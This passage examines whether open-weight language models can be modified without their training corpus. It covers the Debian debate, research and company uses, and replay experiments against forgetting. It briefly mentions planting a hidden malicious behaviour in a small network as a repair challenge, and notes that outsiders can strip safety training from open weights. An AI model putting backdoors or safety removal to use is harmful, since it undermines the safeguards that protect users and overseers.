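Zhou withdrew the proposal on May 8, 2025. In *withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou (2025) wrote that members were not ready to vote and that the result would not have been convincing with so few rival options on the ballot. Nobody knew how many existing Debian packages the rule would affect, so Zhou proposed to scan the archive to find out. Zhou also planned to hide a malicious behaviour in a small neural network and ask people who considered weights the preferred form to repair it by editing the weights directly. That challenge is unnecessarily hard, since a person with the weights can also train the network further.

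Mahinovs and Hartman withdrew their options too. Mahinovs suggested that court rulings on copyright might clarify matters if Debian waited, while Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, regretted that months of Zhou's work had stopped. Debian cancels a resolution when nobody keeps any of its options alive, according to the rule Robinson (2025) quoted in the same discussion. The members later voted on generative AI, but Slashdot's *Debian Decides* shows that the vote was about whether contributors may use AI tools in their work, so it did not settle whether a model without its corpus is free software.

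### Equality between author and recipient

After the withdrawal, LWN reader pabs (2025) proposed in *Back to basics* setting aside the phrase "preferred form" and looking at its purpose. pabs argued that free software aims to give distant recipients about as much access to a work as its author has. Complete equality is impossible, because part of the work exists only in the author's mind and many people can't afford the computers. But if the author withholds the training data, even recipients who can afford the computers have less access than the author.

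This is probably the best argument for treating the corpus as source, because it depends only on whether the author can do something that the recipient can't, not on the comparison with compiling. Another reader, interalia, agreed that a model is less freely modifiable without its data, but thought the rule was meant only to stop people from releasing deliberately unreadable code, and that developers who withhold a corpus mostly have other motives.

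A developer's motive may matter when judging whether it has followed a licence, but it doesn't affect what an outsider can do. The size of the inequality between them does, and it varies with the change being made. The programmer danielthompson gave two examples. If a model lacks information about some group of people, its users may be able to correct this by training it on more text. But if its corpus has made its output contemptuous of women, filtering out the text responsible and retraining would work better than trying to train the contempt away. The same programmer could neither store a modern corpus nor pay to train on it, and so got much the same practical use from models with and without public data, though cheaper computing could change that.

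### Useful changes and equal power

People who say that weights are enough may mean that outsiders can make useful changes without the corpus, or that they can make every change the developer can. The evidence for these two claims is very different, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one.

Almost everyone accepts that people can make useful changes to a model without the training data. Zhou conceded this for fine-tuning. In a May 2025 message to Debian's voting list, a writer who defended the view that training data is source said that weights are clearly sufficient for some of the modifications people want but probably not for all. The writer also wanted source code for other purposes, such as finding out how the developers built a model and whether anyone had tampered with it.

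The claim of equal power is false in general, because retraining a model with particular documents left out requires the corpus. Records of what people have done with open-weight models show how much ordinary work is possible without the corpus.

### What researchers do with open-weight models

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the most systematic count. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, picked eight popular model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and looked for papers that mentioned them in the title or abstract. Out of about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024, they found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. They then recorded what each paper did, and many papers did more than one thing:

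| Use | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

Miller and colleagues write that none of these models had openly available pretraining data. Falcon may be a partial exception, since OSI's volunteers thought it would probably meet their definition under different legal terms, but it accounts for only 12 of the 258 papers. Nearly all of this work therefore used models whose corpora were not public. Of the 174 papers that involved fine-tuning, 149 introduced new data to the model.

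Some of the changes were substantial. A group at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry problems, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then leading closed models, on many chemistry tasks. Other researchers continued pretraining GPT-2 on Spanish text and Llama 2 on medical articles and guidelines. NVIDIA researchers cut a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion, and a Llama model from 8 billion to 4 billion.

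The sample also includes changes that Zhou's appendix said required more than the model. Researchers added Chinese characters to models' vocabularies, and a group at NVIDIA lengthened the input that Llama 2 could handle. Meta's researchers also lengthened Llama 2's input, but that is weaker evidence because Meta had the corpus. Zhou was right that fine-tuning is not the only kind of modification, but outsiders can make at least some deeper changes without the original data and software, contrary to what the appendix suggests. How much quality they lose is still an open question.

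Continued pretraining, where the original corpus should help most, appears in only 8% of the papers. Miller and colleagues suspect that many researchers lack the data and computing power for it. Some may also have avoided it because they had no original text with which to limit forgetting, but the study can't show whether they did. It counts only published work, so it misses projects that failed or that nobody tried because the corpus was secret. Miller and colleagues studied open weights and left the effect of open data to other studies. They suggest that such studies include models like BLOOM and OLMo, whose documented training data lets researchers trace how the data affects behaviour.

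### What companies do with them

Evidence about companies is newer and less systematic. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation attributes this use to the models' low price, ease of customisation, and performance competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen consider the trend dangerous, so they had no reason to promote the models.

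Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one system handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the base model. DoorDash made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, by which it meant at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each.

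These companies evidently built commercial products on models whose corpora they did not have, with little involvement from the Chinese developers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. Outsiders can also remove the safety training from open-weight models without the corpus, as the House Homeland Security Committee warns.

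The investigation is weaker evidence about deeper changes. It does not show how much Airbnb altered Qwen, and *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes fairly ordinary uses: helping customers, writing code and taking inventory. A company can adapt a model to such work while leaving most of it unchanged. The chairmen mainly fear what stays the same. They write that a model can pass from product to product under new names while keeping the training and behaviour its first developer gave it. If they are right, a company can have a great deal of control over the task it cares about but very little over the rest of the model.

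### Why counting modified models settles less than it seems to

Hugging Face lists modified versions under the model they came from. In December 2024 Meta counted more than 85,000 derivatives of Llama there, and in April 2025 Alibaba counted more than 100,000 of Qwen. Neither company had published its pretraining corpus. OLMo, the fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI, had only a small fraction as many derivatives.

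The totals for Llama and Qwen make it very hard to argue that people need the corpus to modify a model at all. But they overstate the amount of serious modification. Compressed copies, mergers of two existing models and amateurs' weekend experiments all count as derivatives, and many derivatives never find a user. Miller and colleagues avoided such data because it is difficult to connect activity on Hugging Face with real effects on research. Download figures are even weaker evidence of modification. Bot Mutiny reports the chairmen's finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the previous year, but a download does not show that anyone changed the model.

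People choose a model to modify mainly because it is already good, so the gap between Qwen and OLMo doesn't show that public training data has little value. In a July 2026 letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen recognised that companies may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. In the independent ranking the chairmen consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company may reasonably choose a model that is stronger at its task over a fully open one, even if the public corpus would have made modification easier.

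Popularity also reinforces itself, because developers write tools and guides for the models that people already use, which makes those models easier to modify and attracts more users. CSET's sample favors popular models because Miller and colleagues chose model families partly by their downloads and their appearances on a performance leaderboard. A fully open model that few people used could not have entered the study, even if those people found its corpus valuable.

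A developer that keeps its corpus secret can train on text it could not republish, which may make its model better. Models with secret corpora could then be popular partly because the secret data helped in the first round of training. Their popularity would not show whether the same data would help someone who modifies the model afterwards.

A fair comparison would hold the model fixed and vary only the data available to the person modifying it. Researchers can do this with a fully open model such as OLMo by fine-tuning the same weights twice, once with some of the original corpus mixed in and once without it.

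## What does the original corpus add to fine-tuning?

Several groups have compared fine-tuning with and without the original data, mostly on small models they pretrained themselves so that they would have the whole corpus. They wanted to know how much of the original data it takes to stop a model from forgetting, and whether that data also affects how well the model learns something new.

### Why fine-tuning causes forgetting

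Fine-tuning repeats the training step from pretraining, but only on the new examples. It doesn't measure how well the model still predicts its old text. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that improves a model's computer code may also worsen its French, and nothing in the training calculation would correct this. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn, starting with adding numbers and reversing digits, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one.

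Write θ₀ for the weights of the finished model and d for the total change that fine-tuning makes to them. Pretraining has already brought the error on the old text, L_old, close to a minimum, so a very small change hardly affects it. For larger changes,

L_old(θ₀ + d) ≈ L_old(θ₀) + ½ dᵀHd

where H describes how steeply the error curves upward in each direction around θ₀. A model therefore forgets more if its weights move further, or if they move in directions where the error curves steeply.

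One way to reduce forgetting is to lower the learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. Marek and colleagues confirmed that this works, but training then takes proportionally more steps, and below a certain rate the extra steps bring no further benefit.

### How replay counters it

Replay adds old text to the training. Marek and colleagues write the combined objective as

L_total = L_new + λL_old

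The first term is the error on the new examples, and it falls as the model learns the new task. The second is the error on a sample of old text. It rises when a change damages an earlier ability, so the next training steps counteract that change. The number λ sets how much the old text counts. At zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning, and at very high values the model hardly changes. The second term mainly resists movement in the steep directions, so replay can protect old abilities while leaving the model free to learn by moving in the others.

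In practice, people often mix the two kinds of text. If each training example comes from the old text with probability p, the average error is (1 − p)L_new + pL_old, which gives the same balance as λ = p/(1 − p). A 1% share of old text corresponds to a λ of about 0.01, and an equal mixture to a λ of 1.

Another version of the second term compares the model's predictions on the old text with those it made before fine-tuning, and penalises any difference. Marek and colleagues tested both versions on a model with 205 million weights, which they had pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Comparing predictions prevented forgetting best, and ordinary replay came close. LoRA, a popular and cheap method that trains only a small set of added weights, learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. (The replay text does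 not have to come from a corpus, since a language model can generate some itself.)

Replay cannot help much if the model has no room for anything new. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to models with 6 million weights while penalising changes to their other predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight was nearly full, and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Developers now often train small models for a very long time, because small models are cheaper to run. The first 8-billion-weight Apertus model, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight. Some forgetting in such models may be unavoidable, even for a developer with the entire corpus.

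Developers can also repair a model afterwards. *Thomson* (2026) describes a project in which models lost some of their ability to handle long inputs during continued pretraining. Extra training on long texts restored this ability, but merging models and then applying the usual post-training also mostly restored it, and the team dropped the extra stage from its final recipe.

### How much old text is enough?

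In the largest set of experiments on this question, Apple researchers Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*) pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on RedPajama V2, a public collection of web text. They then fine-tuned each model on text from 12 sources, such as scientific papers, emails, computer code and European Parliament debates. For each source, they tried five amounts of new text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five shares of the original web text: none, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. This made 1,500 fine-tuning runs.

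A model that trains too long on a small dataset starts to memorise it, and gets worse at predicting similar text that it has not seen. Bethune and colleagues therefore judged each run at the point where the model predicted unseen new text best. There they measured how much its error on RedPajama text had risen, and fitted this formula:

L_pt = L⁰_pt + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L⁰_pt is the error on the old text before fine-tuning, and L_pt is the error afterwards. D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of weights, and p is the share of old text. The other letters are constants, which Bethune and colleagues estimated separately for each source. The formula's predictions were off by about 0.5% on average.

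According to the formula, a model forgets more when there is more new text, because it trains for longer and moves further from its starting point. Larger models forget less. Replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the model's size by 1 + Bp, where p is the fraction of old text. For scientific papers, B is 544, so 1% old text has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times larger. For a set of mathematics exercises, which look very different from web text, B is 9,135, so the same 1% has the effect of making the model 92 times larger.

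The published constants give these predicted rises in the average error per token after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens:

| New text | 41 million weights, no old text | 41 million weights, 1% old text | 1.27 billion weights, no old text | 1.27 billion weights, 1% old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
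| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

On a geometric average, a rise of 0.68 cuts the probability the model assigns to the correct next token to about half its previous value, and a rise of 0.22 cuts it to about four-fifths.

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% of old text is enough to prevent forgetting. This is a fair rule of thumb, but it is slightly overstated for the smallest model, which still forgets a third as much with the old text as without it when trained on scientific papers. The 1% share had almost no effect on how well models learned the new text. When new text was scarce, some old text slightly improved learning, but too much impaired it.

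No amount of replay removes the last 0.05 or 0.06, which is the constant E. Developers usually end pretraining with very small updates that refine the model. Fine-tuning starts again with larger ones, and Bethune and colleagues explain that this undoes some of the refinement even if all the text is from the pretraining data.

A 1% share is also very little text. In one typical run, the model had trained on only about 600,000 tokens of old text, roughly a handful of novels, by the time it performed best. When Bethune and colleagues restricted the supply of old text further, runs with little new text still worked well. But longer runs repeated the old text so often that the model began to memorise it, and forgetting increased.

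The variety of the old text matters as well as its quantity. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with a model that had learned many people's biographies. Replaying one biography of each person prevented noticeably more forgetting than replaying two biographies of half the people, although the amount of text was about the same.

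These results weaken the argument that a secret corpus gives its developer a large advantage in fine-tuning. The developer has trillions of tokens, but most of the benefit of replay seems to come from a small, varied sample. A developer who wanted to help outsiders could publish such a sample, and clear the rights to it far more easily than those to a whole corpus.

The sample size needed for a leading model is harder to estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 2,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the Apple experiments. The formula predicted results for the study's larger models well from the smaller ones, but the difference in size was much smaller. Bethune and colleagues also pretrained every model on 100 tokens per weight, so their formula doesn't cover the nearly full models that Marek and colleagues found hardest to protect. And it measures error on general web text, which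 may not reveal the loss of a particular skill.

### Can old text improve the new skill?

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve results on the new task. People normally use replay to protect old abilities and expect it to make results on the new task slightly worse.

In their main experiments, Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens in total. The general text came from C4, a public web collection. The new material was 4 million tokens of either mathematics (from the FineMath dataset), computer code (StarCoder) or instructions with answers (Flan), which the models saw many times. Kotha and Liang varied the replay fraction ρ, the share of fine-tuning steps that used C4. They shortened pretraining to compensate, so every run had the same total number of steps.

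They report the results as data efficiency. First they trained models in one fixed way on different amounts of new material, and fitted a curve to the error:

L(D) = aD^b + c

For any other method, they could then use the curve to find the number of tokens, D, that would produce the same error. The gain in data efficiency is the ratio between two methods' values of D. A gain of 1.87 times means somebody fine-tuning without replay would need about 7.5 million tokens to match what replay achieves with 4 million.

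Kotha and Liang also tried a schedule that they call mid-training, in which the general and new text belong to one continuous run. The table gives the gains for both settings:

| Change | Compared with | Code | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding replay to fine-tuning | Fine-tuning without replay | 1.09× | 1.49× | 1.87× |
| Mid-training without replay | Fine-tuning without replay | 9.92× | 6.37× | 2.77× |
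| Adding replay to mid-training | Mid-training without replay | 1.53× | 1.85× | 2.06× |
| Adding replay and moving some new material into pretraining | Mid-training without replay | 1.53× | 2.49× | 4.80× |

The two headline gains from replay, 1.87 for fine-tuning and 2.06 for mid-training, are both for instructions. A figure caption in the paper labels them as mathematics results, but this appears to be an error, because the mathematics gains in the detailed results are 1.49 and 1.85.

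The gain for code was small in ordinary fine-tuning. Code was the material least like the replay text, because C4's makers had filtered it out. Replay helped most when the model had seen none of the new material in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of the new material into pretraining, replay stopped helping and sometimes did harm. Someone working with a secret corpus often can't tell which case applies, but can find out by trying a few replay fractions.

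Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons why replaying old text helps with a new task. The error jumps sharply in the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay may reduce the jump or give the model more time to recover. Replay may also stop the model from memorising a small dataset. They illustrate the second idea with a simple statistical model (linear regression with 400 variables), in which replay reduced overfitting. But a standard penalty on large coefficients worked much better in that model and needed no old data. An equivalent for language models might provide this benefit without any old text, though the obvious candidate, a penalty called weight decay, did not do so in their tests.

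Because web text is plentiful, Kotha and Liang used new C4 documents for replay instead of reusing ones from pretraining. The benefit therefore came from having text of the same kind as the pretraining data, and an outsider would not need the exact documents in a corpus to get it.

### The cost of replay, and two tests on Llama

An outsider cannot shorten a pretraining run that has already finished, so replay means extra work. If a fraction ρ of the steps uses old text, only 1 − ρ of them use the new examples, and the run needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps to get through the same new material. Suppose that fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps without replay:

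| Replay fraction ρ | Calculation | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 / 0.99 | 1,010 |
| 25% | 1,000 / 0.75 | 1,333 |
| 50% | 1,000 / 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 75% | 1,000 / 0.25 | 4,000 |

Replay adds very little compute at the 1% share that Bethune and colleagues recommend to limit forgetting. Kotha and Liang tried shares from 25% upwards, which are manageable for most fine-tuning but could require a lot of extra compute in continued pretraining on billions of tokens. Replay can also save time. Marek and colleagues found that it allowed much larger steps without the forgetting that these usually cause, so their small models reached the same level of Spanish sooner.

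Kotha and Liang then tested their advice on the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They didn't have Meta's training data, so they had to choose public text that resembled it.

For the first test, they fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama to navigate websites, using a limited number of human demonstrations. Its score was 32.86% without replay. Mixing in general instructions and answers from public datasets improved this by up to 4.5%, more than mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation task did. But this replay text stood in for Meta's post-training data, so the test shows little about the pretraining corpus.

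The second test is closer to the question because it used SlimPajama, a public collection, for replay in place of Meta's corpus. Kotha and Liang continued the pretraining of Llama on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up only 0.035% of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers draw on. Replay improved accuracy on a Basque test of common-sense reasoning by up to 2%, and a wide range of replay fractions worked.

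So replay still helps in a model with 8 billion weights, and outsiders can benefit from it without the original data. We can't tell from these tests how much more Meta would have gained by replaying its own text.

### Checkpoints from before the final decay

The largest gains in Kotha and Liang's table came from mid-training rather than replay. Without replay, mid-training was between 2.77 and 9.92 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning.

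Most developers shrink the learning rate towards zero by the end of pretraining, because this makes the finished model better at predicting text. Researchers call this decay, annealing or cooldown. Fine-tuning then has to raise the rate again, and it usually starts without the optimizer state, a record of how each weight has been changing. AdamW, the common method, stores two running averages for every weight and uses them to set the size of each step. Kotha and Liang's mid-training schedule avoided both raising the rate again and losing the optimizer state. It held the learning rate steady for the first 90% of the run, lowered it over the last 10%, placed the new material at the end, and kept the optimizer state throughout.

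They infer that outsiders would do better to start from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made before the decay began. They call on developers to release such checkpoints with the optimizer state. If they are right, developers withhold other useful things besides the corpus, and some of these may be more useful for fine-tuning.

The experiment doesn't quite prove this. The new material took up only about the last 3% of the run, so for most of the decay the model was still training on general web text. An outsider with the checkpoint would need similar text to copy the whole schedule. The gains also came from changing several things at once, in models with 150 million weights.

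Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) test the idea more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some with learning rate decay and some without. Before fine-tuning, the models without decay scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best models with decay. After fine-tuning on a public set of instructions, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above them. The advantage remained when they added a mid-training stage and when they pretrained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens.

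Yano and colleagues explain this using the curvature H. They found that its sum over all the weights was two to three times higher in models that had gone through decay, so the same change to the weights does more damage in those models. Among their smaller models, those with higher curvature tended to do worse after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), although there were only a few models to compare.

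*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that, in continued pretraining, models that had gone through less learning-rate decay ended with a lower error on the new text. It recommends that developers release such versions.

Stopping pretraining earlier can also make a model perform better after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the fully open OLMo model with 1 billion weights. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. An outsider can choose the earlier version only if the developer has released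 it.

Some developers release checkpoints from earlier in training. Arcee AI offers *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, a checkpoint of a model with 398 billion weights, for research and fine-tuning. It was saved after 10 trillion tokens, before any decay. The open-weight Ling-3.0 family includes checkpoints from before mid-training and decay, and the Olmo 3 release includes checkpoints from every stage.

Arcee's own advice, however, contradicts the research. In its description of *Trinity-Large-Base*, a later checkpoint from the same run, the company writes that decay typically improves results after fine-tuning, and it suggests fine-tuning from that checkpoint. The later checkpoint had also trained on 7 trillion more tokens, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of decay. But the model has 398 billion weights, far more than any in the experiments, and the gains that Yano and colleagues measured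 were only about a point. The evidence for fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints is promising for small models but remains unsettled for large ones.

A developer that keeps its corpus secret because of copyright or privacy could still give outsiders this advantage by releasing an early checkpoint, without releasing any training text.

### What only the people who pretrain can do

The last row of Kotha and Liang's table shows the effect of moving some of the new material into pretraining, which fine-tuning cannot reproduce. This change raised the gain for instructions from 2.06 times to 4.80 times. On a logarithmic scale, changing only the last stage achieved 46% of the available gain for instructions and 67% for mathematics. For code, replay alone achieved all of it.

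Researchers at a company that curates training data studied this in more depth in March 2026. They call the belief that fine-tuning is the cheapest way to specialise a model "the finetuner's fallacy". They pretrained OLMo-type models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of Dolma, a public corpus. In some runs, 0.1% to 5% of this text came from a 300-million-token specialist dataset, which the models saw repeatedly. The datasets covered chemistry, mathematical proofs and music in written notation. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialist data, including those that had already seen it.

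| Specialist data | Reduction in error after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |

The third column shows how many times fewer pretraining tokens a model needed to match the best result of ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The last column compares the small model with one three times its size that was trained on the specialist data only during fine-tuning. The small model outperformed the larger one on proofs. Including the specialist data in pretraining also raised scores by up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and 4 on a music test, and the models lost less general knowledge during fine-tuning.

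The researchers think that the general text surrounding the specialist data in pretraining keeps the model from memorising that data. A model that had already seen the music data 33 times in pretraining still overfitted less in fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time. Replaying the original corpus during fine-tuning, which was possible for both kinds of model, did not provide the same benefit. When the researchers mixed 10% or 20% of that corpus, Dolma, into the fine-tuning on music, the model without early exposure improved but remained well behind a model that had early exposure and no replay.

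The advantage shrank or reversed for smaller datasets. With 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, long pretraining repeated the data so often that the models overfitted. For the 30-million-token dataset, a better method was to take a checkpoint trained on 180 billion tokens and train it on 20 billion more, 1% of them music. An outsider with an early checkpoint and suitable general text could do the same.

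The company has a commercial interest in persuading customers to put more effort into pretraining data. Its largest model had 3 billion weights, and the reductions in error were modest. Its cost argument depends on heavy use, because training a specialised small model costs more at first than fine-tuning a larger one. The researchers estimate that lower running costs make up the difference only after about a trillion tokens of use.

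Even if the results hold for larger models, publishing an entire corpus would do little to share this advantage, which the developer has mainly because it runs the pretraining. A hospital or law firm that wants its own documents in the pretraining of a leading model needs the developer's cooperation, or enough computing power to pretrain a model itself on a public corpus such as Dolma.

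## Can a secret corpus be replaced or reconstructed?

An outsider without a model's training corpus could try to recover the documents, estimate how much of each kind of text the corpus contained, or find substitute text. For most modifications a substitute would be enough, because replay can work with text of the same kind as the corpus.

Nobody can recover a whole corpus from a modern model's weights, because the weights can't store that much information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, so anything the models retained had to be memorised. They estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits, which is less than 0.002 bits per token if it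 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. An outsider can therefore at most recover fragments of the corpus or find a substitute for it.

### Text the model writes itself

A trained model can produce text resembling its corpus. Marek and colleagues use such text for replay instead of stored data. Before fine-tuning, they save a frozen copy of the model. They prompt the copy with only a marker that opens a document, and it generates the replay text by choosing probable tokens one at a time.

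During fine-tuning they compare the changing model with the frozen copy on this text, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a text x it is

KL = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ₀) · log [ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ₀) / p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) ]

where θ₀ is the original weights, θ is the current ones, t runs over the positions in the text and v over every token in the vocabulary. The sum is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and large if the current model now thinks improbable what the original thought likely. Suppose the original gave two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the current model gives them 0.5 each, that position adds 0.08 to the sum. If it gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the position adds 1.03. As a penalty, the divergence takes the place of L_old in the replay formula.

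This formula does not include the token that actually came next in the text. Ordinary replay trains a model to predict the replay text, so the text has to be something the model ought to predict well. The KL penalty only compares two models' predictions on the text, so the choice of text should matter much less.

In the experiment with 205 million weights described earlier, the KL penalty prevented forgetting about as well when applied to self-generated text as when applied to real text from the corpus. In the smaller test with four arithmetic and sorting tasks, self-generated examples eliminated forgetting entirely. But each training text in these experiments began with a marker specific to its dataset, so Marek and colleagues could prompt the models for text from the right source. Someone who downloads a commercial model usually has only a general marker.

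Marek and colleagues' test on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is closer to an outsider's real situation because the model's corpus is secret. The model has about a billion weights, and Meta had already trained it to follow instructions. Given only the opening marker, it still produced text other than chat, including the start of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. For replay, they tried both self-generated text and a substitute corpus, the public pretraining data of OLMo 3.

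| Replay text | Method | Effect on forgetting, compared with no replay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | KL penalty | Almost eliminated |
| OLMo 3 data | KL penalty | Almost eliminated |
| OLMo 3 data | Ordinary next-token training | Made worse |

The last result probably occurred because predicting OLMo 3 text was a second new task for Llama. It had to learn the patterns of a different corpus while also learning Verilog, and both changed its weights. With the KL penalty, it only had to keep its existing predictions for OLMo 3 text, whether or not they were correct.

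Averaged over many samples, next-token training on text the original model generated pushes the weights in the same direction as the KL penalty. The penalty gives a less noisy signal from the same amount of text because it uses the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, while next-token training treats each sampled token as the one correct answer.

Self-generated replay can only protect what the model can write. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* argues that generated replay in general works much like stored replay but demands more of the pretrained model, which has to reproduce the old knowledge. Rare material is also harder to replay this way, because if one document in 100,000 in the corpus was in a particular language, the model will probably write in that language about as rarely. A developer can look up those documents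 and replay them deliberately, while an outsider can prompt the model for similar text but has to know which abilities are worth protecting.

Neither kind of replay helps much with the nearly full models described earlier. When Marek and colleagues used a strong KL penalty, the small models that had trained longest did not reach the target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

The evidence is strong for small models but thin for large ones. Most experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and only the Llama test used one with a billion. Some teams that could rely on original data also use generated text. NVIDIA published the post-training data for its Nemotron 3 Super model, and the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing a subset of it with answers and chains of reasoning that Nemotron generated. This suggests that the team saw generated text as useful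 even alongside original data, though it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

### Another developer's corpus

The largest test of a substitute corpus was in continued pretraining, where the original should be most valuable. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained several Nemotron and Qwen3.5 models further on legal texts or on German, using roughly 12 billion tokens in each main run. For the Nemotron models, the study replayed text from NVIDIA's own published corpus. Alibaba keeps the Qwen3.5 corpus secret, so the study replayed the Nemotron text for those models too.

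They measured the accuracy that each model lost on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages other than English. These are the results for German, with and without a 32% share of replay:

| Model | Replay text | Points lost without replay | Points lost with replay | Share of the loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 30 billion weights | Its own developer's corpus | 5.0 | 2.3 | 54% |
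| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Nemotron's corpus | 10.8 | 3.9 | 64% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Nemotron's corpus | 9.1 | 4.4 | 52% |

Replaying a borrowed corpus prevented about as large a share of the loss as replaying the model's own. This weakens the claim that secrecy gives a developer a large advantage in continued pretraining. But the comparison is between different models, and Thede and colleagues ran each condition only once. A cleaner test would train Nemotron twice, once with its own corpus and once with a borrowed one.

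Ordinary next-token training on borrowed text helped Qwen, although it had harmed Llama in the Verilog test. Borrowed web text also helped in Kotha and Liang's Basque experiment. The Llama model was much smaller than the Qwen models and had been instruction-trained, and either difference might explain why training on raw documents harmed it. An outsider who is unsure whether such training will help or harm a model can use the KL penalty, which requires running the original model alongside the new one.

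Thede and colleagues did find a weakness in borrowed text, and it concerns their own method. Instead of fixing the share of replay in advance, the method scores a pool of candidate texts at every step and trains on the half with the highest scores. The scores are

- for a replay text, L(θ; x) − L(θ₀; x), which is how much worse the model now predicts the text than it did at the start;
- for a new text, L(θ; x) − L(θ_A; x), where θ_A is a model already specialised in the new subject, so the score is how much there is left to learn.

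Replay starts at zero because the model has not forgotten anything yet. It rises as the model forgets, reaching between 19% and 32% of the text by the end of training, and it concentrates on the kinds of text where the model's performance has dropped most.

This worked very well with Nemotron. At the same level of legal learning, the model lost 4.9 points on the tests with the method, compared with 6.7 with a fixed 10% of replay. With Qwen, the method kept factual knowledge about as well as fixed replay did but was worse at protecting reasoning and mathematics. After training on German, the 9-billion-weight model lost about 10 points in those areas without replay, about 6 with the new method, and fewer with fixed replay. The method's scores measure where Qwen is getting worse at Nemotron's text, which is apparently an imperfect guide to what it is losing in reasoning. The borrowed corpus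 therefore worked well as general replay text but less well for detecting damage.

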